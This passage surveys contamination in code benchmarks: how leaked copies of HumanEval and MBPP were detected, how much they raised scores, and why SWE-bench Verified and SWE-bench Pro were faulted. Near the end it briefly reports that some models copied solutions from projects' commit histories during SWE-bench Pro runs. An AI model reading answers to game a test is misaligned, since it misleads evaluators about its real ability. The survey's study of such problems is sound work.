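HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021, so their problems can end up in training data. Researchers call this contamination, but they use the word loosely to cover several cases. Training data may contain a benchmark problem or its solution word for word. It may also contain a rephrased copy, with the task reworded or the names in the program changed. Such copies often turn up in synthetic data, which is text that a language model wrote for training other models. Developers may also train on thousands of other short Python exercises in the same style.

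Only verbatim and rephrased copies of benchmark problems are contamination in the strict sense. Training on similar exercises teaches a model a skill that also works on new ones, though the skill may be narrow.

### Early checks and the spread of copies

OpenAI relied on hand-written problems to avoid testing recall, while Austin and colleagues at Google searched their training text for MBPP's reference solutions. They compared the lines of each solution with every document except conversations and non-English pages. They ignored spaces at either end of a line and skipped lines that occur more than twice in MBPP, such as a bare "return". For each problem, they kept the document with the most matching lines. More than half of the solution's lines matched for 32 of the 974 problems (3.3%), and only one or two lines matched for 91.5% of the problems.

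This check misses copied solutions with renamed variables, and it did not cover problem statements. Dai and colleagues later found many MBPP problems on open websites such as the programming tutorial site GeeksforGeeks, and a leakage-detection tool flagged 65.4% of the test problems. They suspect this is because Google allowed its crowdworkers to consult the internet. If they are right, many MBPP problems were online before the benchmark existed.

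Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, searched public GitHub code for each of HumanEval's 164 prompts. They found every prompt at least 43 times, with a median of 99, often in exact copies of the whole dataset. Matton and colleagues, who work at the AI company Cohere, add that benchmark problems may also enter training data when customers use them to test a commercial model and the company later trains on a sample of customer requests. When they gave one unnamed commercial system fragments of HumanEval prompts that left the task unclear, it still returned the exact reference solution, which is hard to explain without memorization.

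### How researchers look for copies

The method that takes the least computation is to search for identical text. For GPT-3, OpenAI counted 13 matching words in a row as contamination, and for GPT-4 it used 50 matching characters. *Text-to-Code Generation with Modality-relative Pre-training* (2024) applied exact matching to the problem descriptions in one model's training data and found one HumanEval problem and no MBPP test problems. Light rewording is enough to defeat this method. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues tested a search for ten matching words in a row on 100 rephrased HumanEval problems, and it found none of them.

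Fuzzy matching allows small differences. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) compared each reference solution with every passage of the same length in the training code. They gave each passage a score of up to 100 based on how many single-character edits would turn one text into the other. They then compared the structure of the 500 closest passages with the solution's, using Dolos, a tool that teachers use to catch plagiarism. Dolos breaks a program down into its grammatical parts, so different variable names and indentation don't matter. They took the higher of the two scores and called a problem "seen" if it reached 100.

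Text matching and structural matching each catch copies that the other misses. One MBPP problem asks for the smallest number of squares that add up to a given number. Its solution appears almost unchanged in the training code, but inside comments, which Python ignores, so the text score is 91 and the structure score is 0. Structural matching also produces false matches. An MBPP solution that counts the positive numbers in a list gets a perfect structure score against a function that counts numbers of zero or less.

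Yang and colleagues used embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together for texts with similar meanings, to find the training examples nearest to each benchmark problem. GPT-4 then judged whether each example was a rephrased copy. On rephrased Python versions of HumanEval, this method reached an F1 score of 0.995. F1 combines the share of flagged pairs that are real copies with the share of real copies that are flagged, and a perfect method scores 1.

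Di, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *TRACER*, tested the same method on 540 pairs they had labelled by hand, and it scored only 0.29, even with GPT-5 as the judge. It never flagged an unrelated pair, but it found only 17% of the overlapping ones. Much of the gap comes from the definition of overlap. Of the 265 pairs labelled as overlapping, 128 share only the central idea of the solution. In one such pair, the first task is to print the longest string in a list, and the second is to return the longest string with ties broken alphabetically. TRACER's own method scored 0.92. It also discards trivial tasks, such as adding up a list, because these are common in textbooks. This removed 18.61% of the pairs it had flagged.

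All of these methods need the training data, which most companies keep secret, but rewording tests need only the model. A model that has memorized a problem should do much worse when the wording changes slightly, while one that has learned the underlying task should do almost as well. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight open models on 19 benchmarks. They rephrased each problem five times, moving further from the original each time, and recorded the largest drop in quality between consecutive versions. On most code-writing benchmarks, most models had low sensitivity, below 0.4. Across the models, sensitivity was higher on MBPP than on the other code-writing benchmarks.

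A high value does not prove memorization, since a model that performs a task unreliably also fails when the wording changes. Djiré and colleagues also note that a low value can mislead, because a model trained on many variants of one problem may tolerate rewording without having learned anything more general.

### What the searches found

Riddell and colleagues searched two open collections of code, the GitHub part of the Pile and 60 gigabytes of Python from the Stack, for solutions to HumanEval and MBPP problems. In the Pile, they found perfect matches for the solutions to 12.2% of HumanEval problems and 3.6% of the 500 MBPP test problems. In the Stack, the figures were 18.9% and 20.8%, although the Stack's makers had already removed exact copies of both benchmarks.

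The Pile came out in 2020, before either benchmark, so its 20 HumanEval matches can't be leaked copies of HumanEval. Programmers had already written the same short functions, or ones with the same structure. Sixteen of those 20 problems are also among the 31 that matched in the Stack, so about half of the Stack's HumanEval matches may be ordinary code as well. By contrast, only 2 of MBPP's 104 Stack matches also appear in the Pile, which suggests that people copied MBPP's solutions after 2021, or that the Stack covers more of the websites' code.

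Another widely quoted figure, that 8 to 18% of HumanEval overlaps with training data, comes from Yang and colleagues. They counted problems for which GPT-4 found a rephrased version in samples of three large collections: 14 problems (8.5%) in 16 gigabytes of RedPajama, 26 (15.9%) in 2.4 gigabytes of StarCoder's training data, and 31 (18.9%) in 4 gigabytes of the Stack. The complete collections probably contain more. Later papers sometimes omit these details. For example, *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) describes the figure as "direct overlap" with training datasets, which suggests verbatim copies.

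Synthetic data contained rephrased problems too. Yang and colleagues found versions of 21 HumanEval problems (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. One HumanEval problem is to add up the numbers from 1 to n, and CodeAlpaca has the same exercise in clumsier English. Nobody can tell from the text whether the model was recalling HumanEval or had produced one of the most common beginner's exercises.

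Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report the broadest and most recent search in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They examined about 260 gigabytes of training data for Olmo 3, an open model, including all the data from the later training stages and a random 1% of the rest. They found at least one "semantic duplicate" of every MBPP problem. The filters that companies and researchers commonly use, applied together, removed 0.57% of the duplicate pairs.

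Their broad definition of a duplicate explains part of this result. It includes any training example that states the same task, states a more general one, or supplies the key idea. For any given MBPP problem, they estimate that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are duplicates. Across the roughly 420 problems in their experiments, that would amount to about a sixth of all training examples, unless many examples count for several problems. With a definition this broad, overlap reflects how common MBPP's tasks are as much as whether anyone copied them.

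| Study | Data searched | What counted as a match | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin and colleagues | Google's training text | More than half of the solution's lines | – | 3.3% |
| Riddell and colleagues | The Pile, GitHub part | Perfect score for text or structure | 12.2% | 3.6% |
| Riddell and colleagues | The Stack, Python part | Perfect score for text or structure | 18.9% | 20.8% |
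| Yang and colleagues | Samples of three code collections | Rephrased version, according to GPT-4 | 8.5% to 18.9% | – |
| Yang and colleagues | CodeAlpaca, synthetic | Rephrased version, according to GPT-4 | 12.8% | – |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | Part of Olmo 3's training data | Same task, more general task or key idea | – | 100% |

### How much copies raise a score

Yang and colleagues deliberately trained the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama on rephrased HumanEval problems, and its score rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, above the 67.0% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. Training on solutions translated into C instead raised the score from 36.0% to 48.2%, so some of the benefit carried over between languages. The extra training included little other data, however, whereas in ordinary training a few copies of a benchmark problem are scattered among billions of other lines.

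Riddell and colleagues measured the effect of having benchmark problems in training data under ordinary conditions, by comparing models' scores on problems that were in their training data with their scores on problems that were not. The models included StarCoderBase, which was trained on the Stack, and CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile.

| Model | Benchmark | Seen problems (%) | Unseen problems (%) | All problems (%) |
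|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase, 15.5 billion parameters | MBPP | 71.2 | 33.8 | 41.6 |
| StarCoderBase, 15.5 billion parameters | HumanEval | 64.5 | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| CodeGen-NL, 16 billion parameters | HumanEval | 60.0 | 8.3 | 14.6 |

StarCoderBase's lead on the seen problems probably comes from its training data rather than from those problems being easier. They could have been easier, since programmers write simple functions more often and models solve them more often. Riddell and colleagues checked this for MBPP by giving the 104 problems with matches in the Stack to CodeGen-NL, which had not trained on the Stack. It solved 11.5% of them, compared with 19.6% of all MBPP problems, so the seen problems were harder for a model that had not seen them.

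The same check can't show whether high scores on seen HumanEval problems come from recall or from the problems being easy, because most of the problems that matched in the Pile also matched in the Stack. StarCoderBase failed some MBPP problems even though its training data contained at least ten close matches to each solution. One of these problems had a vague description ("find the closest smaller number than n") and a one-line solution, n − 1.

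Spiesberger and colleagues studied how training on some benchmark problems affects a model's performance on the others. They trained Olmo 3 on half of MBPP, using either exact copies of the problems or rephrased versions that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved, and tested it on both halves.

| Extra training | Seen half of MBPP (%) | Unseen half of MBPP (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
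| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Rephrased copies | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar examples that are not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Training on exact copies mainly raised scores on the copied problems, as one would expect from memorization. Training on rephrased copies raised scores about equally on both halves of MBPP, and raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points. Each score has a standard error of three to four points, so the 7.2-point gain on unseen MBPP problems could be chance, but the HumanEval gain is slightly larger than its margin of error. When the same experiment was run on a set of logic stories, scores rose only within the benchmark, which is why Spiesberger and colleagues call the effect shallow. The gains on code carried over to another benchmark, which looks more like learning to write short functions.

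Matton and colleagues saw a narrower gain from evol-instruct, a popular synthetic dataset of about 110,000 programming requests. They found that many of the requests were equivalent to HumanEval problems. Adding the dataset to the training of one of Cohere's models raised the HumanEval score by 9% and the MBPP score by 2%, but did not change the score on LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems), a set of 161 new problems they had written.

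Training data may resemble benchmark problems even if no one copied them, because there are only so many short, self-contained exercises. A synthetic dataset with 100,000 of them may cover most of what anyone would think to ask. In that case, it hardly matters whether a model memorizes or generalizes, because few questions of this type are new. Training on such a dataset then has nearly the same effect as contamination. Developers can also fit a model to the benchmarks without changing its training data, by releasing whichever version scores best on them.

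### How much of the rise leakage explains

Leaked copies of HumanEval can't explain Codex's initial score of 28.8%, because OpenAI had not yet published the benchmark, though GitHub already held similar functions. If StarCoderBase had done no better on the problems in its training data than on the rest, its score would have fallen from 41.6% to 33.8% on MBPP and from 30.5% to 22.6% on HumanEval. The HumanEval drop probably overestimates the effect of leakage, because the problems in the training data may be easier. A drop of about eight points is large relative to a score of 30% but small relative to the rise from 30% to above 95%.

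A similar calculation limits how much leaked problems could have raised GPT-4's score. OpenAI reported finding 25% of HumanEval in the model's training data, as Yang and colleagues note. Even if GPT-4 passed all 41 of those problems only because of the leak, its official score of 67% would mean that it solved about 69 of the other 123, or 56%, roughly twice Codex's rate. This limit may be too low, because OpenAI searched for matching characters and would have missed rephrased copies.

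Scores on LBPP point the same way. Annotators with experience of programming contests wrote its problems without copying from websites or language models, and reviewers rejected about a third of the suggestions. Matton and colleagues tested 28 models released before or around the time they published it in July 2024. These are some of the results:

| Model | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) | LBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
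| Llama 2 7B | 17 | 19 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75 | 70 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 82 | 80 | 53 |
| Mistral Large | 92 | 74 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 | 78 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 80 | 63 |

From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, scores rose 15 points on HumanEval and 26 points on LBPP, a benchmark these models had almost certainly not trained on. Most of the improvement in this period therefore came from real gains in skill at short Python problems.

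Matton and colleagues suggest that the changes in ranking may mean some models had overfitted to the older benchmarks. Mistral Large came first on HumanEval and fifth on LBPP. But its lead over GPT-4o on HumanEval was about three problems, too few to be meaningful, and a harder test separates strong models better whether or not the old one has leaked. GPT-4o's drop from 90% on HumanEval to 63% on LBPP doesn't measure leakage either. LBPP would be harder even if HumanEval had never leaked, because its annotators had to write problems that a strong Cohere model could not solve.

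Rewording prompts has not settled whether models memorized the benchmark problems. Akli and colleagues changed HumanEval's prompts by removing a requirement, using vaguer words or adding typing errors, and gave the results to ten models. For every 100 programs that the changes broke, about 40 that had been wrong became right. The broken programs might have been memorized, but a model solving the problem afresh might also fail when the changes affect its only description, one short docstring. On longer contest problems, which state each requirement several times, the changes fixed almost exactly as many programs as they broke. In some of those cases, deleting a detail helped because the detail had steered the model towards a familiar but wrong method, so the model was recalling a type of solution rather than a particular benchmark problem.

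Comparing older and newer problems has a similar weakness. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 data-science tasks from Stack Overflow. Pass rates were on average 3.5% lower on the 96 tasks posted after June 2024 than on the 904 earlier ones. GPT-5.4 passed 67.6% of the earlier tasks and 60.4% of the later ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 59.3% and 63.5%. With only 96 later tasks, differences of this size can be due to chance. Models released in 2026 have also probably trained on text from after June 2024, so the later tasks may be in their training data too.

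The evidence doesn't show whether the strongest models score well because of leakage or skill. A model that solves 160 of HumanEval's 164 problems must have solved at least 129 of the 133 that did not match in the Stack, so the overlap that Riddell and colleagues measured is far too small to account for the score. But all 164 prompts appear on GitHub dozens of times, and a large model may have seen every one. Developers of these models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't identify a group of unseen problems for comparison. The tasks are also easy enough that a capable model should solve nearly all of them without having seen them, so either leakage or skill could produce a score near 100%. A set of new, equally easy problems could distinguish the two explanations, but LBPP is harder than HumanEval and the Stack Overflow tasks test other skills.

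## 2024 to 2026: Harder variants, dated problems and repository tasks

As the strongest models approached the maximum score on the older benchmarks, most researchers built harder tests. Some kept HumanEval's format but made the problems more difficult. Others collected programming-contest problems with known publication dates, so that they could test a model on problems newer than its training data. The biggest change was to take tasks from real software projects, where a model has to change existing code.

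### Harder problems in the same format

In late 2024, Yu and colleagues built HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro by pairing each problem in the original benchmarks with a harder one that builds on it. A model has to write a function for each. For example, if the original problem is to add up a list of numbers, the harder one might be to find the row of a table with the largest sum. Yu and colleagues call this self-invoking code generation because the second function calls the first.

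The language model DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the companion problems, with a proposed solution and test inputs for each. Yu and colleagues ran the solutions to get the expected results and corrected errors by hand. In the first round, 64.0% of the proposed HumanEval Pro solutions worked, and by the third round all of them did.

The table shows the results of five strong models. Each "Pro" benchmark has two columns because Yu and colleagues ran it once without a solved example in the prompt and once with one.

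| Model | HumanEval (%) | HumanEval Pro, no example (%) | HumanEval Pro, one example (%) | MBPP Pro, no example (%) | MBPP Pro, one example (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 97.6 | 76.2 | 84.8 | 68.3 | 81.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.1 | 72.6 | 79.9 | 66.4 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 75.0 | 77.4 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.2 | 72.0 | 76.2 | 69.3 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.2 | 77.4 | 82.3 | 71.4 | 76.5 |

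Without an example in the prompt, o1-mini solved 35 fewer problems on HumanEval Pro than on HumanEval. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had the best score on HumanEval Pro, 77.4%, but solved only two more problems than o1-mini.

The harder problems lowered every score but didn't widen the gap between the best and worst of the five models, which was 12 problems on HumanEval and 9 on HumanEval Pro without an example in the prompt. HumanEval Pro left room for later models to show a lead, which HumanEval no longer did, but it didn't separate the 2024 models any more clearly.

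Some of the extra difficulty also came from the format. Including one solved example, which shows the model the expected format, raised o1-mini's score by 14 problems on HumanEval Pro and by about 49 on MBPP Pro. Yu and colleagues found that undefined names were the second-largest source of errors, after failed tests, and that many replies lacked the correct function header.

Instruction tuning raised the HumanEval score of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, by nearly 27 points. It didn't help on the slightly harder problems in HumanEval Pro, where the tuned version scored 33.5% and the base version 37.2%.

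MHPP (Mostly Hard Python Problems) has 210 new problems, 30 for each of seven kinds of difficulty that Dai and colleagues identified while studying models' errors on HumanEval. These include long descriptions with irrelevant text, newly invented rules, unusual inputs and solutions with many steps. The average description has 167.6 words, and the average problem has 14 tests. Twelve annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer science wrote the problems, and reviewers searched the internet for existing copies. The tests and solutions are private, so researchers submit programs and receive a score.

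GPT-4o had the best score on MHPP, 51.1%, compared with 91.0% on HumanEval. GPT-4 Turbo scored 45.1% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 29.6%. On the problems with many steps, the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo was 33 points. MHPP therefore separated models of different generations well. However, it has only 210 problems, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points on a score near 50%, so the 6-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo is uncertain.

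### Problems with a publication date

Private tests keep solutions out of training data, but researchers still send the problem descriptions to the companies whose models they test. In 2024, Jain, Han and colleagues instead built LiveCodeBench from problems on the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, starting with contests from May 2023, and recorded when each problem appeared. Later releases add newer problems.

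The dates let researchers look for leakage without seeing the training data. They calculate a model's pass rate on each month's problems and compare the months before and after its training cut-off, the date of its newest training data. The model can't have trained on the later problems, so if its pass rate drops at the cut-off and stays low, it probably benefited from having seen some of the older problems or their solutions.

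A drop can also mean that the contests became harder, which a second model can help rule out. Suppose model A solves 50% of the problems from before its cut-off and 35% of those from after it. Model B, whose cut-off is earlier than any of the problems, solves 30% in both periods. The contests were then about equally hard, and leakage is the likelier reason for A's drop. If B's score had also fallen, the newer problems were probably harder.

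Jain and colleagues found that DeepSeek's code models did markedly worse on LeetCode problems published after about September 2023, and that GPT-4o's performance dropped similarly near its own cut-off late that year. They also found that some open models nearly matched GPT-4 on HumanEval but were far behind it on LiveCodeBench. Overfitting to HumanEval could explain this gap, but a harder test would have widened it anyway.

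A problem's publication date guards against contamination only until someone trains a model on newer data, so the set needs constant renewal. A new model can be safely tested only on the newest problems, and there may be few of them. With 100 problems, a score of 50% has a margin of error of almost 10 points. Scores from different years also cover different problems, so the top scores from 2024 and 2026 don't form a single rising curve as HumanEval's do.

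New problems can also be too easy. In June 2025, a team that included programming olympiad medallists released LiveCodeBench Pro, with 584 problems from Codeforces, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics. The team criticised LiveCodeBench for flaws including weak tests that let wrong programs pass and a poor balance between easy and hard problems. The best model at the time solved 53% of LiveCodeBench Pro's medium problems and none of its hard ones.

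That result soon looked dated. In September 2025, a group of OpenAI models solved all 12 problems of the ICPC world finals. Because several models worked together, the result isn't directly comparable with a benchmark's single attempts, but it shows how quickly models were improving on problems this hard.

### SWE-bench Verified and why OpenAI dropped it

SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task is based on an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature that a programmer has since resolved. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Hidden tests determine whether it succeeds. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and pass after it, while the rest passed all along and check that the change breaks nothing.

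Many of the original SWE-bench tasks had vague descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. It reported that GPT-4o scored 33.2% at the time of release.

According to Morph (2026), a company that sells tools for coding agents, the median fix in SWE-bench Verified changes 4 lines, and 161 of the 500 tasks need only one or two. The average HumanEval solution is longer, at 7.8 lines. But a model working on a repository has to find which of thousands of lines to change, a skill HumanEval doesn't test.

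On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 30 tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives faulty tasks and contamination as the reasons for the decision.

To look for faults, OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, which is 82 of the 138:

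- In 49 tasks, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. One test file loads a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix with any other function name fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour outside the description. One original fix dealt with three separate issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
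- Seven tasks had other faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model had trouble with. The audit therefore provides little evidence about tests that are too lenient, which mostly affect tasks that models pass.

Morph lists a score of 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by September 2026. A model with that score must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty tasks. It may have guessed the unstated requirements from the surrounding code or known them from its training data. If no model could solve the faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, which would explain why progress had slowed when the best score was 80.9%.

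OpenAI had already seen signs of the latter in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require an "edit_only" parameter that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the project had introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the solutions and 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. For some tasks, each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description.

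The examples that OpenAI published vary in strength:

- GPT-5.2 wrote the original two-line fix for a task in Django, a framework for building websites. Its prompt contained a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. A good programmer could write the same two lines from that hint.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another project word for word. The comment was in the code before the fix, so this shows that the model had memorized the project but not necessarily the solution.
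- Gemini 3 Flash described the issue and gave the exact fix when it had only the task's identification number. Memorization of the task is the only plausible explanation.

OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks showed strong contamination. Its evidence therefore shows that models had seen some solutions, but not how many points this added to their scores.

The scores had also bunched together. In Morph's list from September 2026, the models ranked 8th to 15th scored between 80.0% and 80.6%, a range of three tasks. No two of them could differ significantly in a single run, because the sign test needs at least six disagreements. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and runs only the 484 tasks that it could validate on its own computers.

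### SWE-bench Pro as the successor

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. The Center for AI Safety also added the benchmark to its public dashboard, explaining in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that frontier models were approaching the ceiling of earlier benchmarks.

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Scale published 731 of them, held back 858 for later checks, and bought access to the private code of 18 startups for the other 276. The public and held-back tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Scale expected this to discourage companies from training on the code. The average fix changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. Scale also wrote requirements for each task, so that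 models would not fail tests over details they could not have inferred.

At release, the best scores on the public tasks were 23.3% for GPT-5 and 23.1% for Claude Opus 4.1, both of which scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Eight months later, the best score had risen to 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

Better models account for only part of that rise. Scale AI's current leaderboard lists GPT-5 at 41.8% on its high reasoning setting, 18.5 points more than at release. The early runs probably had a cost cap and a limit of 50 turns, where in each turn the agent acts once and sees the result. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page describes later runs with no cost cap and a limit of 250 turns. The looser limits, perhaps with the higher reasoning setting, may explain about a third of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%.

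The best score in late 2026 depends on who ran the test and on which tasks:

| Set-up | Best model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public tasks, run by each developer with its own software | Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.9 |
| Public tasks, run by Scale | Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5 ± 3.1 |
| Private tasks, run by Scale | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51.5 ± 5.5 |

These figures come from Morph's collection, and Scale's leaderboard also lists the public-task figure for Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta. Scale hasn't listed Claude Opus 5.5, so the gap between the first two rows reflects both a stronger model and a different set-up. GPT-5.2 Codex scored 56.4% with OpenAI's set-up and 41.0% with Scale's. SWE-bench Pro is nearly saturated by the developers' scores but still has plenty of room by Scale's.

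Models do worse on the private tasks. GPT-5.4 drops from 59.1% to 43.4%, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.9% to 23.4%. Models may have learned some of the public projects' code in training, despite the licences. The startups' code may also be harder to work with, and the two sets share no projects that would allow a fair comparison. OpenAI also ran its contamination probes on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified. No model reproduced a complete fix.

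The tests were a bigger problem. The day after OpenAI's announcement, the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026) on the forum LessWrong reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help. Many tests barely checked the required behaviour. In one task, users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one. In another, the tests accept only a wrong program, because they date from before the project fixed a bug that treated the operator "is not one of" as "is one of". A program that correctly reports that 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4 fails.

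Later in 2026, OpenAI audited all 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them based on the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts, and OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two separate ways. In the first, AI agents with access to each project's code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

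Models can pass some broken tasks. If all 30% were impossible, no model could score above 70%, but the best score was already 80.3%, so that model must have passed at least a third of them. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers judged that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks have this fault, and the agents judged that 4.1% do. Because weak tests raise scores while overly strict ones lower them, the true maximum score can't be calculated from the share of broken tasks alone.

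Models could also find answers without solving the tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. A licence that discourages training on the code can't prevent a model from reading the answer during the test.

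Scale released a second version on 22 September 2026, according to Morph. It has 642 public tasks, and the reference solutions pass all of them. The grading procedure now cuts the agent off from the internet and checks its work in a fresh environment. The new set has 89 fewer tasks than the old one, but OpenAI's estimate implies that about 220 of the old tasks were broken. Unless Scale added new tasks, it must have repaired many of them or judged them to be sound. The passing reference solutions don't prove that the remaining tasks are sound, because tests that are too strict can accept the reference solution and still reject other correct ones.

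### Stricter grading

Other developers have tried to leave more room for scores to rise by grading solutions more strictly. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, asked more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects to write tasks for its FrontierCode benchmarks, and each spent over 40 hours per task. A solution has to work and be good enough for the maintainers to accept into their project. A model that fails any of the most important criteria gets zero for the task.

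Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for eight models on the new version and on the previous one, FrontierCode 1.1:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 (%) | FrontierCode 2.0 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2, Cognition's own model | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
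| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

On FrontierCode 1.1, the eight models were within 10.7 points of each other, although the best had solved little more than half. On the new version, the range is 27.8 points. Cognition replaced version 1.1 long before any model reached the maximum score, which is closer to what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation than to saturation. HumanEval Pro had lowered scores without spreading the models out, so the wider range here probably comes from the kind of criteria Cognition added. Many of them cover things the prompt doesn't mention, such as fixing the same bug in a related part of the code.

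*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a benchmark from Replit, a company with an online tool for building software. An agent builds 17 complete web products through 241 successive requests, and a second agent then tests each finished product in a browser. A build succeeds only if it passes all its test plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the 544 test plans but produced a fully working product in at most 65% of builds.

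Much of that gap comes from the scoring rule. Each product has 32 test plans on average. If a model had a 98% chance of passing each plan, independently of the others, it would pass all 32 only about 52% of the time. An all-or-nothing rule can therefore leave room for higher scores even when models pass nearly every test plan. That room may not last, since the share of working builds on the public products rose from 3% to 53% over three releases of one model family.

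### How long the replacements lasted

The table lists each replacement's best score at release and best recent score, along with HumanEval's scores for single programs for comparison.

| Benchmark | What changed | First top score | Latest top score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | – | 37.7% (July 2021) | 97.6% (late 2024) | About 3 years |
| HumanEval Pro | Model reuses its own solution | 77.4% (late 2024) | – | – |
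| MBPP Pro | Model reuses its own solution | 71.4% (late 2024) | – | – |
| MHPP | Longer, harder problems with private tests | 51.1% (2024) | – | – |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Recent, harder contest problems | 53% of medium problems, 0% of hard ones (June 2025) | – | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes in real projects | 33.2% (August 2024) | 95.0% (September 2026) | About 2 years |
| SWE-bench Pro | Larger fixes in more projects | 23.3% (September 2025) | 89.9% (September 2026) | 1 year |
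| FrontierCode 2.0 | Stricter criteria for quality | 45.5% (October 2026) | – | – |

Of the benchmarks with two scores, SWE-bench Verified lasted longest. OpenAI relied on it for 18 months, and its top score took about two years to reach 95%. Scores on SWE-bench Pro started ten points lower but rose much faster, with the best passing 80% within eight months. Passing 80% took at most 18 months on SWE-bench Verified and about 20 months on HumanEval, if the outside test of GPT-4 in 2023 counts.

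A low first score is therefore a poor guide to how long a benchmark will last. Models were improving faster by 2026, and the looser limits on SWE-bench Pro also helped raise scores. The type of task probably matters too. When SWE-bench Verified came out, finding and fixing a fault in a large project was new work for most models. SWE-bench Pro has bigger tasks of the same kind, but by then developers had spent a year improving their models at this kind of work. HumanEval Pro also extends a familiar kind of task, and models had only 23 points left to gain when it came out.

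Publication dates let a benchmark's makers replace leaked problems with newer ones for as long as people hold contests. Dating the problems is the only change since 2021 that deals with contamination in public problems. It doesn't make a test harder, so it can't delay the point at which models master it.

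## 2022 to 2026: Measuring a benchmark's lifetime by dates and thresholds

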